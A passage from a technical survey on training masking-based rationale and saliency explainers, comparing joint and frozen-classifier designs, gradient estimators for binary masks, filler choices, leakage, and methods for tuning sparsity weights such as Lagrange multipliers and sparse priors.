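| Saliency matching | Full | Selector and predictor | Unmasked accuracy |
| Frozen classifier | Full | Selector only | None |

### Masked input only

In this design, introduced in the first section, the loss is the cross-entropy on the masked input plus λ times the mask penalty, and each training step updates both networks. Lei and colleagues' system and iFAM both work this way. iFAM is an image classifier built to ignore backgrounds, described by Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2025) in *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations*.

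The predictor works from the masked input in deployment, just as in training, so masked accuracy is the only accuracy users get. If the selector drops the decisive words, the predictor has no other access to them. But a mask of exact zeros and ones, applied directly to the input, guarantees that the predictor never receives the removed content.

### Masked and full input

Here one predictor learns to classify both versions of each input. Write x̃ for the masked input, with some filler in place of the removed parts, and z(x) for the embedding, the list of d numbers that the predictor computes just before its final layer. A typical loss is

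$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p_\theta(y \mid x) - \log p_\theta(y \mid \tilde{x}) + \lambda R(m) + \frac{\mu}{d}\lVert z(\tilde{x}) - z(x)\rVert^2$$

Each step runs the predictor once on x and once on x̃, then adds the losses and updates both networks. The last term, a consistency loss with weight μ, pulls the two embeddings together so that the predictor uses similar features in both cases. Formby and colleagues use this design for images. If the final layer is linear, halving every embedding and doubling that layer's weights leaves the predictions unchanged but cuts the consistency loss to a quarter, so a fall in this loss is weak evidence that the predictor is using more similar features for x and x̃.

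The same weights serve two tasks, so accuracy on either could fall, but the loss can be small. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) describes fine-tuning language models on a mixture of complete and randomly masked texts. Performance on complete texts did not fall, and on some tasks it rose, perhaps because masking reduces overfitting. Training took roughly twice as many epochs and was unstable on two reasoning tasks. The result shows that one model can handle both kinds of input, but because the masks were random, it does not show how a learned selector would affect accuracy.

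### Saliency matching

In this design, the predictor always classifies the full input, and an extra loss term pulls its saliency map towards the mask. A saliency map scores each region by its influence on the prediction. Grad-CAM, a common way to compute one, starts from the feature maps $A^k$ in a late layer of an image network. It weights each feature map by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that map, adds up the results and sets negative values to zero:

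$$\Phi_y(x) = \max\left(0, \sum_k \alpha_k A^k\right), \qquad \alpha_k = \operatorname{mean}_{i,j}\frac{\partial f_y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

The two networks have separate losses. In ALIGN, by Hong and colleagues, the main terms are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{classifier}} = -\log p_\theta(y \mid x) + \lambda_3\, d(\Phi_y(x), m)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{selector}} = \left(1 - \left[p_\theta(y \mid m \odot x) - p_\theta(y \mid (1-m) \odot x)\right]\right)^2 + \lambda_1 \lVert m \rVert_1 + \lambda_2 S(m)$$

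where d measures the mismatch between the two maps and S penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. If the classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.90 on the kept part and 0.30 on the rest, the difference is 0.60 and the squared term is 0.16.

As the previous section described, the two networks update in turn, but the matching term still acts on the classifier's weights, so unmasked accuracy is at risk. The guarantee is also weaker than with masked input, since every pixel still reaches the classifier. Late feature maps combine information from large areas, so a saliency map can highlight only a bird even though the features there also carry information about the water behind it. Another weakness is that the selector's loss relies on the classifier's response to masked images, which the classifier's own loss does not include.

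### A frozen classifier

The simplest way to protect accuracy is not to touch the classifier. The designer trains it normally, fixes its weights, and then trains only a selector. A general form of the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\log p_\theta(c \mid m \odot x) + \beta\, D((1-m) \odot x) + \lambda R(m)$$

where c is the class to explain and D measures how well the removed part still supports a prediction. Gradients pass back through the classifier to the selector, but only the selector changes. The final prediction comes from the full input, so its accuracy is exactly that of the full-input baseline.

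*Listenable Maps for Audio Classifiers* (Paissan, Ravanelli and Subakan, 2024) applies this to sound. Its method, L-MAC, uses a spectrogram, a picture of how strong each frequency is at each moment. The selector takes the classifier's four deepest internal representations and produces a mask over the spectrogram. The masked spectrogram is combined with the original recording's timing information (phase) to turn it back into sound, so a user can listen to the explanation. The loss raises the probability of the classifier's chosen class on the kept sound and lowers it on the removed sound. It does this even when that class is wrong, so the mask also explains mistakes.

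The term for removed sound favours large masks, not small ones as Paissan and colleagues describe, because keeping the entire recording would leave nothing recognisable in the removed part. The other classification term also favours large masks, so only the separate size penalty favours small ones.

A successor, LMAC-TD, produces the explanation directly as a waveform. In *LMAC-TD*, Mancini, Paissan and colleagues (2024) tested both methods on mixtures of two recordings. The classifier gave the explanation the same class as the original in 81% of cases for L-MAC and 87% for the best-balanced version of LMAC-TD, compared with 35% for an older audio method. On single recordings, the reported figures are 42% for L-MAC and 91% for LMAC-TD, but that gap is doubtful. L-MAC and most older methods have agreement, sparseness and complexity scores on single recordings that are all about half their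 scores on mixtures, while LMAC-TD's scores hardly differ. This suggests a scaling error in the older methods' scores, including L-MAC's, so the mixtures give the safer comparison.

For photographs that may contain several objects, Stalder, Perraudin and colleagues (2022), in *What You See is What You Classify*, train a selector called the Explainer to explain a frozen classifier called the Explanandum. The Explainer produces one mask per class in a single pass. During training, the system merges the masks of all classes present in the photograph by taking the largest value at each pixel. The loss has four terms:

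- a classification loss on the kept part;
- a term that pushes the class probabilities on the removed part towards uniform;
- an area term that penalises large masks and sets bounds on each present class's mask;
- a smoothness term.

The area bounds apply to mask values sorted from largest to smallest. With ten pixels, a minimum of two and a maximum of five, the loss rises if either of the two largest values is below 1 or if any value after the fifth is above 0. Between those bounds, only the ordinary size penalty applies. Stalder and colleagues use the true labels as targets so that the Explainer can learn about objects the classifier missed. They acknowledge that this requires a classifier that makes few errors on the training data. If the classifier is often wrong, its own decisions are the better target.

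A method can also do without a selector. Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, take an ordinary trained classifier and optimise a fresh mask for each input. Their method, MaRC, adjusts the mask by gradient descent until the kept words strongly indicate the class and the removed words do not. A size penalty keeps the mask small. To favour phrases, each word i has a weight $w_i$ and a width $\sigma_i$, and influences its neighbours through a bell-shaped curve. The mask value of word j is

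$$m_j = \operatorname{sigmoid}\left(\sum_i w_i \exp\left(-\frac{(i-j)^2}{\sigma_i}\right)\right)$$

where the sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Another penalty favours large widths, so neighbouring words tend to stay or go together.

Brinner and Zarrieß tested MaRC on a BERT language model trained to classify movie reviews. MaRC matched human-marked spans better than any other post hoc method they tried, with a span F1 of 0.163 compared with 0.125 for the next best. Its token F1 of 0.473 was also the highest, but keeping every word would score up to about 0.48, because annotators marked about 31% of the words. On comprehensiveness, a measure of faithfulness, MaRC scored 0.518, compared with 0.728 for Shapley value sampling, which measures the effect of adding words in random order. Without the loss term for removed words, MaRC's comprehensiveness fell to 0.304.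 MaRC takes two to three minutes per review, which is too slow for many uses.

### Whether joint training is still necessary

Brinner and Zarrieß conclude that rationale extraction doesn't require a specialised model. Ntrougkas, Mezaris and Patras (2025), in *P-TAME*, argue more generally that post hoc methods can explain the best image classifiers without reducing their performance. Their selector trains against a frozen classifier and then needs only one pass per image. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, observe that companies usually start from general-purpose models and lack the expertise to build interpretable ones. A frozen-classifier method is also practical for these companies because it works with whatever model they already have.

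If the only aim is to explain an existing model without losing accuracy, this is a strong case. The evidence that the explanations are as good as those from joint training is weaker. Brinner and Zarrieß left jointly trained rationale models out of their comparison, partly because the faithfulness tests they used apply to existing classifiers. Their results show that MaRC competes well with other post hoc methods, but they don't show whether it matches joint training.

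The main objection to using a frozen classifier is that it was never trained on masked inputs. A selector trained against it may find masks that exploit its odd reactions to blanked-out regions, and a low probability on the removed part may reflect the classifier's unfamiliarity with masked inputs rather than missing evidence. In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, models fine-tuned only on complete texts did worse when every word was masked than if they had always guessed the most common class, so the blank input was misleading them. Models trained with masked texts did not have this problem.

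How much this matters depends on the network. In *Masking Strategies for Background Bias Removal in Computer Vision Models*, Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers on photographs of 200 bird species and tested them with the background blacked out. The accuracy of ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network, fell from 88.0% to 77.5%. Retraining only its final layer on masked images raised accuracy to 85.7%, so most of the drop came from the lack of training on masked images rather than from lost information. The accuracy of the largest vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a set of patches, fell only from 89.8% to 88.9%.

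The same effect occurs in graphs. *RAW-Explainer* (Kubo, Lamichhane and Difallah, 2025) explains a network that predicts missing facts in a knowledge graph, a web of entities joined by labelled links. A useful explanation may keep a few dozen links out of hundreds of thousands, leaving a graph very different from the one the network trained on. Kubo and colleagues therefore train a second network, the evaluator, on graphs with links removed at random, more often far from the entity in question. They then freeze the evaluator and use it to train the selector. A version of the evaluator trained with uniform removal was about as accurate as the original network on the full graph and more accurate as links were removed. The drawback is that the selector learns from the evaluator rather than from the model it is meant to explain, so Kubo and colleagues run the final test of each explanation on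 the original model.

They keep the evaluator frozen because, if it trained alongside the selector, it could learn to use links with low mask values. Joint training can also make the maps less specific to one classifier. Phang, Park and Geras (2020), in *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability*, compared selectors trained against a fixed image classifier with selectors trained against a pool of classifiers that kept learning from masked images. With the best loss, the changing pool reduced localisation error, which measures mismatch with human-drawn boxes, from 35.7% to 33.4%. But Phang and colleagues warn that maps from the changing pool show what could matter to many classifiers and may be inadequate for explaining a particular one. The fixed classifier gave the better score, 0.07 compared with 0.13 (lower is better), on a measure that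 combines a classifier's confidence in the highlighted region with the region's size.

The objection therefore supports training on masked inputs more than it supports joint training. A designer can fine-tune the classifier on a mixture of full and randomly masked inputs, measure its accuracy, freeze it, and then train the selector. Any loss of accuracy occurs before the selector exists, and the selector explains the classifier that users will have. Random masks may still differ from learned ones, which is why Kubo and colleagues remove distant links more often. Joint training remains necessary when the goal is to change what the classifier relies on, because a frozen classifier that recognises birds by their background will keep doing so even if a mask clearly reveals it.

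### Gradients through a yes-or-no mask

A yes-or-no mask has no slope for training to follow, and there are four common remedies.

REINFORCE, the policy gradient described in the previous section, samples a hard mask and uses the resulting loss to make that mask more or less likely:

$$\nabla_\phi\, \mathbb{E}[L(m)] = \mathbb{E}\left[L(m)\, \nabla_\phi \log p_\phi(m \mid x)\right]$$

The predictor receives real zeros and ones, but the estimates are noisy.

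Gumbel-softmax replaces the yes-or-no choice with a graded one. For a word with keep probability π, it draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and computes

$$m = \operatorname{sigmoid}\left(\frac{1}{\tau}\left[\log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi} + \log\frac{u}{1-u}\right]\right)$$

All the randomness comes from u, so m changes smoothly with π and ordinary gradients apply. The temperature τ controls how close m comes to 0 or 1. With π = 0.6 and u = 0.3, the sum in brackets is 0.405 − 0.847 = −0.442, which gives m = 0.39 at τ = 1 and m = 0.012 at τ = 0.1. A low temperature makes the mask nearly binary, though m never reaches exactly zero. At low temperatures, most draws also have almost no gradient and a few have a very large one.

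Bastings and colleagues designed HardKuma to produce exact zeros and ones while keeping a usable gradient. It starts from the Kumaraswamy distribution, which covers the numbers between 0 and 1 and has two shape parameters, a and b, set by the selector for each word. The method stretches that range to run from l, slightly below 0, to r, slightly above 1, and then clips whatever falls outside:

$$k = \left(1-(1-u)^{1/b}\right)^{1/a}, \qquad t = l + (r-l)k, \qquad m = \min(1, \max(0, t))$$

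Take a = b = 0.5, l = −0.1 and r = 1.1, and suppose the random draw is u = 0.5. Then k = (1 − 0.5²)² = 0.5625, and stretching gives t = −0.1 + 1.2 × 0.5625 = 0.575. This is already between 0 and 1, so m = 0.575. Raising a to 0.51 with the same draw gives m = 0.583, and that small change is what the gradient measures. Other draws reach the ends:

| Draw u | After the first formula, k | After stretching, t | Mask value, m |
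|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.036 | −0.057 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.563 | 0.575 | 0.575 |
| 0.9 | 0.980 | 1.076 | 1 |

A clipped draw has no gradient, but the size penalty still does, because the probability of an exact zero has a formula and training can directly penalise the expected number of words with a non-zero mask value. With these settings, the mask value is 0 with probability 0.16, 1 with probability 0.21 and between 0 and 1 with probability 0.64, so HardKuma can produce exact zeros but does not guarantee them. At test time, Bastings and colleagues use the most likely of these three outcomes. Here that is a value between 0 and 1, which would multiply the word by about 0.53.

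On beer reviews, HardKuma did better than its paper's reimplementation of the REINFORCE method at the same selection rate. For palate, 89.8% of the words HardKuma selected fell within human annotations, compared with 80.5% for the REINFORCE method.

The straight-through estimator uses a hard mask to compute the prediction but a soft one to compute the gradient. In the Gumbel-softmax example at τ = 1, the predictor would receive 0, because 0.39 rounds down, while the selector would update as if the value had been 0.39. iFAM uses this method because its guarantee requires a hard mask. The gradient is biased because it uses the slope at 0 or 1 to estimate the effect of switching between them. Suppose the loss at mask value m were 0.7 + 0.3m − 0.5m². Keeping the word would lower the loss from 0.7 to 0.5, but the slope at m = 0 is positive, so the update would make the selector less likely to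 keep it.

Sampling the mask isn't always worthwhile. Phang and colleagues trained most of their selectors with plain soft masks, and most of the mask values settled near 0 or 1 anyway. With the same filler, the lowest localisation error was 38.1% with Gumbel-softmax sampling and 33.6% without it.

### What replaces the removed parts

Zeros are the simplest filler, but for an image classifier a black patch is itself a visible shape. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) calls the resulting distortion missingness bias. Blacking out pixels pushed predictions towards unrelated classes and interfered with the use of the remaining pixels. It also made LIME's explanations indistinguishable from random ones. Vision transformers can avoid this problem because they can drop the masked patches and need no filler. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025)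 gives examples in which transformers with dropped patches classify partly masked images correctly, while ResNet-50, a convolutional network, assigns the same images to plausible but wrong classes.

A filler can also hide an object's removal. Blacking out a black cat changes little, so its mask values become meaningless. For images, Brinner and Zarrieß therefore average the loss over several fillers.

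Formby and colleagues use matched noise, with the mean and standard deviation (SD) of the image's own pixels:

$$\tilde{x} = m \odot x + (1-m) \odot N, \qquad N = \operatorname{SD}(x)\,\varepsilon + \operatorname{mean}(x)$$

where ε is standard Gaussian noise. This keeps overall brightness and contrast close to those of the original image. It doesn't make the filled region look natural, because real neighbouring pixels resemble each other and independent noise does not. More elaborate fillers have not been clearly better. In Phang and colleagues' tests with a changing pool of classifiers, localisation error was 33.2% with plain zeros, 34.2% with blur, and 33.6% and 38.7% with two methods that paint in a plausible background.

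In text, masked words are usually replaced with zeros, a special mask token, or the padding token that fills short texts up to a standard length. Brinner and Zarrieß use padding because classifiers learn that it carries no information. But padding usually comes at the end of a text, so classifiers are rarely trained on it in mid-sentence. Models such as BERT are pretrained with a mask token, but fine-tuning on complete texts can undo the effect of that training, as the below-baseline scores show.

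No filler removes the information in the mask's shape, so a bird-shaped hole still suggests a bird. A predictor trained jointly with the selector can learn to use such shapes. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) reports that when a fixed colour fills the removed pixels, the shape alone can carry almost as much information about the class as the masked images do. The paper proposes estimating each missing pixel from its neighbours and adding a little noise, which makes the boundary harder to detect.

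### Soft masks, late masks and leakage

With zeros as filler, a soft mask may hide nothing, because the predictor can scale faint content back up, as A2R's second predictor can. If every mask value is 0.1, multiplying by ten restores the image. The size penalty is the same as if the selector had kept a tenth of the pixels and removed the rest, because the mask values have the same sum. Formby and colleagues discourage this by penalising the distance between the distribution of mask values and a target distribution with an average of 0.29 and most of its values near 0 and 1. Their noise filler also helps, because a mask value of 0.1 then gives 0.1x + 0.9N, and multiplying by ten amplifies the noise along with the image.

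A jointly trained predictor can learn to undo the mask's dimming, and a frozen classifier may tolerate low contrast well enough for faint regions to affect its output. Rounding the mask to zeros and ones and measuring masked accuracy again tests for both problems and takes little compute. A large drop in accuracy means the model was using faint regions.

The second leak comes from masking too late. Some systems mask deep features instead of the input. By the last layers, each feature depends on a large part of the image, not just the patch at its own location as these systems assume, so the features that remain after the background ones are removed still contain background information. The same happens in text when attention weights select among the states of a recurrent network, which reads words in sequence. Madsen and colleagues point out that such a network can move information between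 positions, so a high weight on a position doesn't identify the word that mattered.

In their 2023 bird experiments, Aniraj and colleagues measured the effect by applying the same masks at different depths of ConvNeXt-B. They used two test sets, one of ordinary photographs and one with the same species pasted onto new backgrounds.

| Where the mask applies | Accuracy, ordinary photographs | Accuracy, new backgrounds |
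|---|---|---|
| No mask | 89.6% | 76.2% |
| After the last stage | 88.8% | 78.4% |
| After the second-to-last stage | 89.0% | 80.0% |
| On the image itself | 90.3% | 87.0% |

Late masking raised accuracy on new backgrounds by only 2.2 points, while masking the image raised it by 10.8 and slightly improved accuracy on ordinary photographs. The masks came from a separate network trained on bird outlines drawn by people, so the experiment isolates the effect of where the mask is applied but doesn't show that a selector trained only on labels would find the bird.

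In a transformer, masking the image also means keeping the removed patches out of every later layer. iFAM does this by adding −∞ to the attention score between any two patches if either is masked, which makes the attention weight exactly zero.

### From need to design

| Need | Design | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The prediction must not use the removed content | Masked input only, with a hard mask on the input | Masked accuracy against the full-input baseline |
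| The same model must work with and without a mask | Masked and full input | Both accuracies, with the mask rounded to 0 and 1 |
| The model must use the full input but rely less on irrelevant regions | Saliency matching | Unmasked accuracy, including on changed backgrounds |
| The deployed model cannot change, and many inputs need explanations | Frozen classifier with a trained selector | How often the kept part alone gets the same prediction |
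| The deployed model cannot change, and only a few inputs need explanations | Frozen classifier with a mask optimised for each input | The same agreement, under several fillers |
| The model can change once, but explanations must then describe a fixed model | Fine-tuning on random masks, then freezing the classifier and training a selector | Unmasked accuracy before and after fine-tuning |

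## Setting the weight on the mask terms

The weight λ largely determines how much of each input the mask keeps, and therefore how much accuracy the system loses. Choosing such a weight is a common problem in machine learning. *You Only Train Once* (2025) reports that 10 of the first 20 papers in the online list for CVPR 2024, a large computer vision conference, minimise a weighted sum of losses. Many papers publish their loss weights, but the right value depends on details of the loss that differ between projects.

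### Why a published λ does not transfer

Some papers penalise the number of words that the mask keeps, and others penalise the share. Lei and colleagues and Bastings and colleagues add up the mask values over all positions. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, divide that sum by the length of the text. With λ = 0.01 for the sum and λ = 1 for the average, the two penalties are equal at 100 words but differ tenfold at 1,000:

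| Input length | Words kept (20%) | Summed penalty, λ = 0.01 | Averaged penalty, λ = 1 | Cost per word, summed | Cost per word, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 words | 20 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 words | 200 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.001 |

On the longer input, the summed penalty for a 20% mask is 2.0. An empty mask gives a total loss of only 0.69, the cross-entropy of an even guess between two classes, so the selector gets a lower loss by keeping no words. Moving λ = 1 from code that averages the penalty to code that sums it makes the problem worse. Each word kept then adds 1.0 to the loss, which is more than a perfect prediction could remove, so the best mask is empty for inputs of any length.

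A fixed penalty per word makes sense when one clear sentence settles the label, however long the document is. When the evidence grows with the text, a fixed penalty per share of the document is more suitable.

Squared penalties depend even more on length. *Learn from A Rationalist* (Dai and Goebel, 2026) penalises the squared difference between the number of kept parts and a target number. If the target is 10% and the mask keeps 12%, the penalty before weighting is 4 on a 100-word input and 400 on a 1,000-word input. The paper's inputs are similar in size, with 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) per film review and 196 patches per image, so its experiments would not have exposed this problem.

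The effect of a given weight also depends on the scale of the classification loss. For beer reviews, Bastings and colleagues tried the weights from Lei and colleagues, 0.0002 to 0.0004 per kept word. These are large enough to matter because the task is to predict ratings between 0 and 1, and the squared error with the full text is only about 0.009. Keeping 20 words at 0.0003 each adds 0.006, two thirds of that error. The same penalty would have almost no effect in a two-class task with cross-entropy, where the loss on a blank input is 0.69. With 100 classes, that loss rises to 4.61.

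Dividing each mask term by its largest possible value removes some of these differences. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) do this in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, for a model that combines several small networks, called experts, to predict which answers people prefer. One term encourages the model to rely on few experts for each input, and they divide it by the logarithm of the number of experts so it always lies between 0 and 1. The term selects experts rather than parts of the input, but the same normalisation works for masks. λ still needs tuning, because the classification loss keeps its own scale.

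### A logarithmic sweep

The usual method is to fully train one model for each of several widely spaced weights, such as 0.001, 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10. Paranjape and colleagues tried weights from 0.0001 to 1 in the baselines that penalised mask size.

The selection rate often changes abruptly as the weight changes. Gallego-Posada, Ramirez and colleagues (2022), in *Controlled Sparsity via Constrained Optimization*, penalised the number of active units in an image classifier. More than 80% of the units stayed active as the penalty's weight rose through several orders of magnitude, and then the share suddenly dropped below 40%. The penalty has the same form as one on a mask, although they used it to shrink the network rather than to mask its input.

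A coarse sweep should therefore locate the jump, and further runs should divide the interval around it. If the mask is too large at λ = 0.1 and too small at λ = 1, the next value to try is about 0.32, halfway between them on a logarithmic scale. In an experiment in *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025), this kind of search needed seven runs to bring a network to the desired 50% density.

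Sometimes no λ gives the desired mask size. In the three-signal problem, an objective that counts errors keeps three signals or one, but never two. Ramirez and colleagues give a simple continuous example: minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x below a limit. The weighted sum is

$$\cos x + c \sin x$$

For every positive c, this curve is concave, so its lowest point is at one end of the interval. That point is x = π/2 when c is below 1 and x = 0 when c is above 1. No value of c puts the minimum at the correct answer, which lies between the two ends. More generally, minimizing a weighted sum can find only the trade-offs on the convex lower edge of the set of achievable losses. If the selection rate jumps as the weight changes, a finer sweep may therefore be unable to find the rates in between.

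### A penalty that acts only above a target size

Jain and colleagues modified the size penalty so that it is zero until the mask exceeds a chosen share d of the text:

$$R(m) = \max\left(0,\; \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} m_i - d\right)$$

Here L is the number of words. With d = 0.20, a mask that keeps 25% of the words has a penalty of 0.05 at any text length, and one that keeps 15% has none. The designer now specifies a mask size, and λ only has to be large enough that exceeding that size does not lower the total loss.

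The formula sets only an upper limit, and training can end well below it. One likely reason is that the penalty shrinks the mask early in training, and the predictor then adapts to very short texts, so training does little to push the selector to add words back. Dai and Goebel's squared penalty also discourages masks that are too small. They chose the λ with the lowest loss on validation data (examples kept aside for such choices) among the values that brought the selection rate within 1% of the target. Even then, one of their models used a target of 9.5%, while the other text models used 10%.

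### A target rate enforced by a Lagrange multiplier

Bastings and colleagues let training adjust λ until the mask reaches a chosen selection rate r. Their objective is

$$\max_{\lambda}\min_{\theta,\phi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[-\log p_\theta(y \mid m \odot x)\right] + \lambda\left(R(\phi) - r\right)$$

where R(φ) is the expected selection rate. The two networks lower this loss while λ, now called a Lagrange multiplier, moves to raise it. After each batch of examples, with step size η, the update is

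$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda + \eta\,(R - r)$$

If the mask is too large, λ rises and selection becomes more expensive. If the mask is too small, λ falls. Here are three updates with a target of 0.20, η = 0.5, λ starting at zero and made-up selection rates:

| Update | Selection rate | Distance from target | Change in λ | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | +0.60 | +0.300 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 0.50 | +0.30 | +0.150 | 0.450 |
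| 3 | 0.15 | −0.05 | −0.025 | 0.425 |

Real training takes thousands of smaller steps. In Bastings and colleagues' version, λ can become negative, which makes the term reward larger masks, so training pushes the mask toward an exact rate. If the rate is only an upper limit, λ should not go below zero.

After the third update, λ is still 0.425 although the mask is already too small, so the mask may keep shrinking. Gallego-Posada and colleagues reset the multiplier to zero as soon as the network meets its limit. This works for an upper limit, but it would not work for a target that the mask should match exactly, because keeping the mask at its target usually takes a constant penalty.

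Ramirez and colleagues compared fixed weights with multipliers on a small classification task where the average predicted probability of one class had to be at least 70%. None of the 20 fixed weights they tried produced an average of 70%, but 15 of the same 20 values worked as step sizes for the multiplier. Accuracy was 84% with the multiplier and 74% with the fixed weight that came closest to 70%. They acknowledge that a finer sweep might have found a suitable fixed weight. The multiplier added about 5% to training time in this task and less than 2% in a larger one.

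The evidence on masks is more mixed. On beer reviews, HardKuma selected exactly the percentage of words that Bastings and colleagues set as the target, either 13% or 7%. On a task that compares two sentences, they set a target of 10% of the links between words, and the model used 8.5%. With yes-or-no masks trained by REINFORCE, the multiplier was unstable and sometimes made the model select every word. HardKuma's expected selection rate can be computed exactly, which probably helps, since sampled masks give only a noisy estimate of it.

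Ramirez and colleagues recommend constraints for firm requirements and fixed penalties for preferences. Bastings and colleagues use both in their beer experiments. A multiplier enforces the selection rate, and a penalty with a fixed weight, chosen from four values, discourages selecting scattered words.

A designer who can tolerate only a small drop in accuracy could instead limit the classification loss and minimise the mask's size. An empty mask meets any limit on the selection rate, but a limit on the loss may be impossible to meet. A multiplier that never stops growing is a sign that the limit on the loss is too strict. With either constraint, a model that meets the limit on the training data can miss it on new data.

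### The sparse prior

Paranjape and colleagues replace the size penalty with one on the selector's probabilities. The designer chooses a prior π, the probability of keeping a sentence before reading it. The selector gives sentence j a keep-probability $\theta_j$, and the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log p(y \mid m \odot x)\right] + \beta \sum_j \left[\theta_j \log\frac{\theta_j}{\pi} + (1-\theta_j)\log\frac{1-\theta_j}{1-\pi}\right]$$

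The bracket is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the selector's choice and the prior. With π = 0.1, a keep-probability of 0.5 costs

$$0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.1} + 0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.9} = 0.805 - 0.294 = 0.511 \text{ nats}$$

| Keep-probability | Cost per sentence, π = 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.105 |
| 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.511 |
| 1 | 2.303 |

Paranjape and colleagues found that the method was less sensitive to β than the size penalties were to λ, and they fixed β at 1 and tuned π between 0.05 and 0.50 instead. The table compares the average share of sentences kept under this method and under a size penalty with a threshold. MultiRC is a reading comprehension task, and Evidence Inference is a task of identifying what a clinical trial found.

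| Task | Target | Size threshold | Sparse prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 20% | 17% | 21% |
| MultiRC | 25% | 11% | 26% |
| Movie reviews | 40% | 38% | 42% |
| BoolQ | 20% | 4% | 22% |
| Evidence Inference | 20% | 10% | 20% |

The sparse prior controls the average keep-probability well, but that is weak evidence that the selector made firm choices. In a ten-sentence text with π = 0.1, keeping one sentence and dropping the other nine with certainty gives a KL penalty of 2.303 + 9 × 0.105 = 3.25 nats. In a balanced two-class task, a perfect prediction lowers the prediction loss by only 0.69 nats compared with guessing. At β = 1, the total loss is therefore lower if the selector leaves every keep-probability near 0.1 and raises those of the useful sentences only slightly.

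The published figures fit this account. If a selector kept each sentence at random with probability π, and texts had the maximum length used, the standard deviation of the mask size would be 1.26, 1.68, 2.94, 2.00 and 1.79 sentences on the five tasks. The reported spreads are 1.24, 1.67, 3.02, 1.91 and 1.61. Paranjape and colleagues label them variances, but the close match suggests that they are standard deviations. At test time, the system ranks the sentences and keeps the top share π, so small differences in probability are enough. A user who sampled masks from the same selector instead could get nearly random explanations.

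Ranking can also replace the size penalty. Jain and colleagues' system, FRESH, trains an ordinary classifier, scores each word by attention or gradients, and keeps a fixed share of the text, either the top-scoring words or the highest-scoring continuous passage. A second classifier then trains only on the kept text. The selection rate is exact and there is no λ to tune, but the selector does not adapt to the final predictor as it would in joint training.

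### Warm-up

At the start of training, the predictor classifies no better from the full text than from an empty one. Every mask then has about the same classification loss, so the size penalty alone decides, and the selector moves towards keeping nothing. A warm-up avoids this by holding λ at zero for $t_0$ epochs and then raising it to its final value over T more:

$$\lambda_t = \lambda \min\left(1, \max\left(0, \frac{t-t_0}{T}\right)\right)$$

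With $t_0$ = 5, T = 10 and a final λ of 0.5, the weight is 0 at epoch 5, 0.25 at epoch 10 and 0.5 from epoch 15 onward. A Lagrange multiplier that starts at zero provides a similar warm-up because it takes time to grow.

After a long warm-up on complete inputs, the predictor may perform poorly when the mask begins to shrink, because it has not been trained on partial inputs. Mixing randomly masked inputs into the warm-up avoids this.

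Dai and Goebel also lower the mask's temperature exponentially during training, from 5 to 0.1, so it is about 0.71 halfway through. Early masks are soft and give steadier gradients, while later ones are nearly binary.

These schedules make it harder to choose which saved version of the model to use. If λ rises during training, the total loss may be lowest during the warm-up, when the mask still keeps everything. Recomputing the validation loss of every saved version with the final λ makes the comparison fair, as does considering only versions whose selection rate is close to the target.

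### Picking the final model

The simplest rule is to choose the model with the best validation accuracy or loss. Bastings and colleagues did this for the beer reviews, but first tuned the models to select similar amounts of text. Without that step, the rule favours large masks, because predictors usually do better with more text. *What to Learn, and How* (2021) describes training three models with sparsity weights of 0.15, 0.25 and 0.35 and keeping the one with the shortest rationales that still had reasonable accuracy. That rule balances short rationales and accuracy, but someone else could apply it differently unless "reasonable" is defined by a numerical threshold.

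Accuracy is also a poor guide to when to stop training. In *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020), sufficiency and comprehensiveness tended to keep fluctuating after accuracy had settled. Two saved versions of a model with the same accuracy can therefore differ in explanation quality, and a single measurement may happen to be of an unusually good version.

Paranjape and colleagues instead tuned their models for overlap with human annotations. For beer reviews, only the test set had annotations, so they tuned on it, which makes the reported overlap optimistic. Even when the annotations come from validation data, tuning on them gives the selector indirect human help, although it trained only on class labels.

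Choosing by overlap alone can also favour masks that are too large. On movie reviews, marking the whole text gave a span-overlap score of 47.3, compared with 39.6 for the sparse prior.

Unequal tuning can distort comparisons between methods. *Breaking Free from MMI* (2025) describes tuning the basic model by hand and reusing its settings for two variants, which may put the variants at a disadvantage. *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment for Self-explaining Rationalization* (2023) reports its own method at its best validation accuracy, but reports the reimplemented baselines at their best overlap on the test set. This deliberately favors the baselines, but their scores are therefore not estimates of performance on new data.

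Choosing a model from the Pareto front lets the designer postpone the decision until after training. The designer trains many models and discards any that another model matches or beats on every measure and beats on at least one. The remaining models show how much accuracy is lost with each improvement in explanation quality.

### A worked Pareto search

Resck, Raimundo and Poco (2024), in *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers*, searched for such a front in text classification. Their classifiers have no selector. They receive the full text, and LIME or SHAP (a method based on Shapley values) explains them afterwards. Human rationales enter through an extra training loss:

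$$\mathcal{L} = w_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + w_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{rationale}}, \qquad w_1 + w_2 = 1$$

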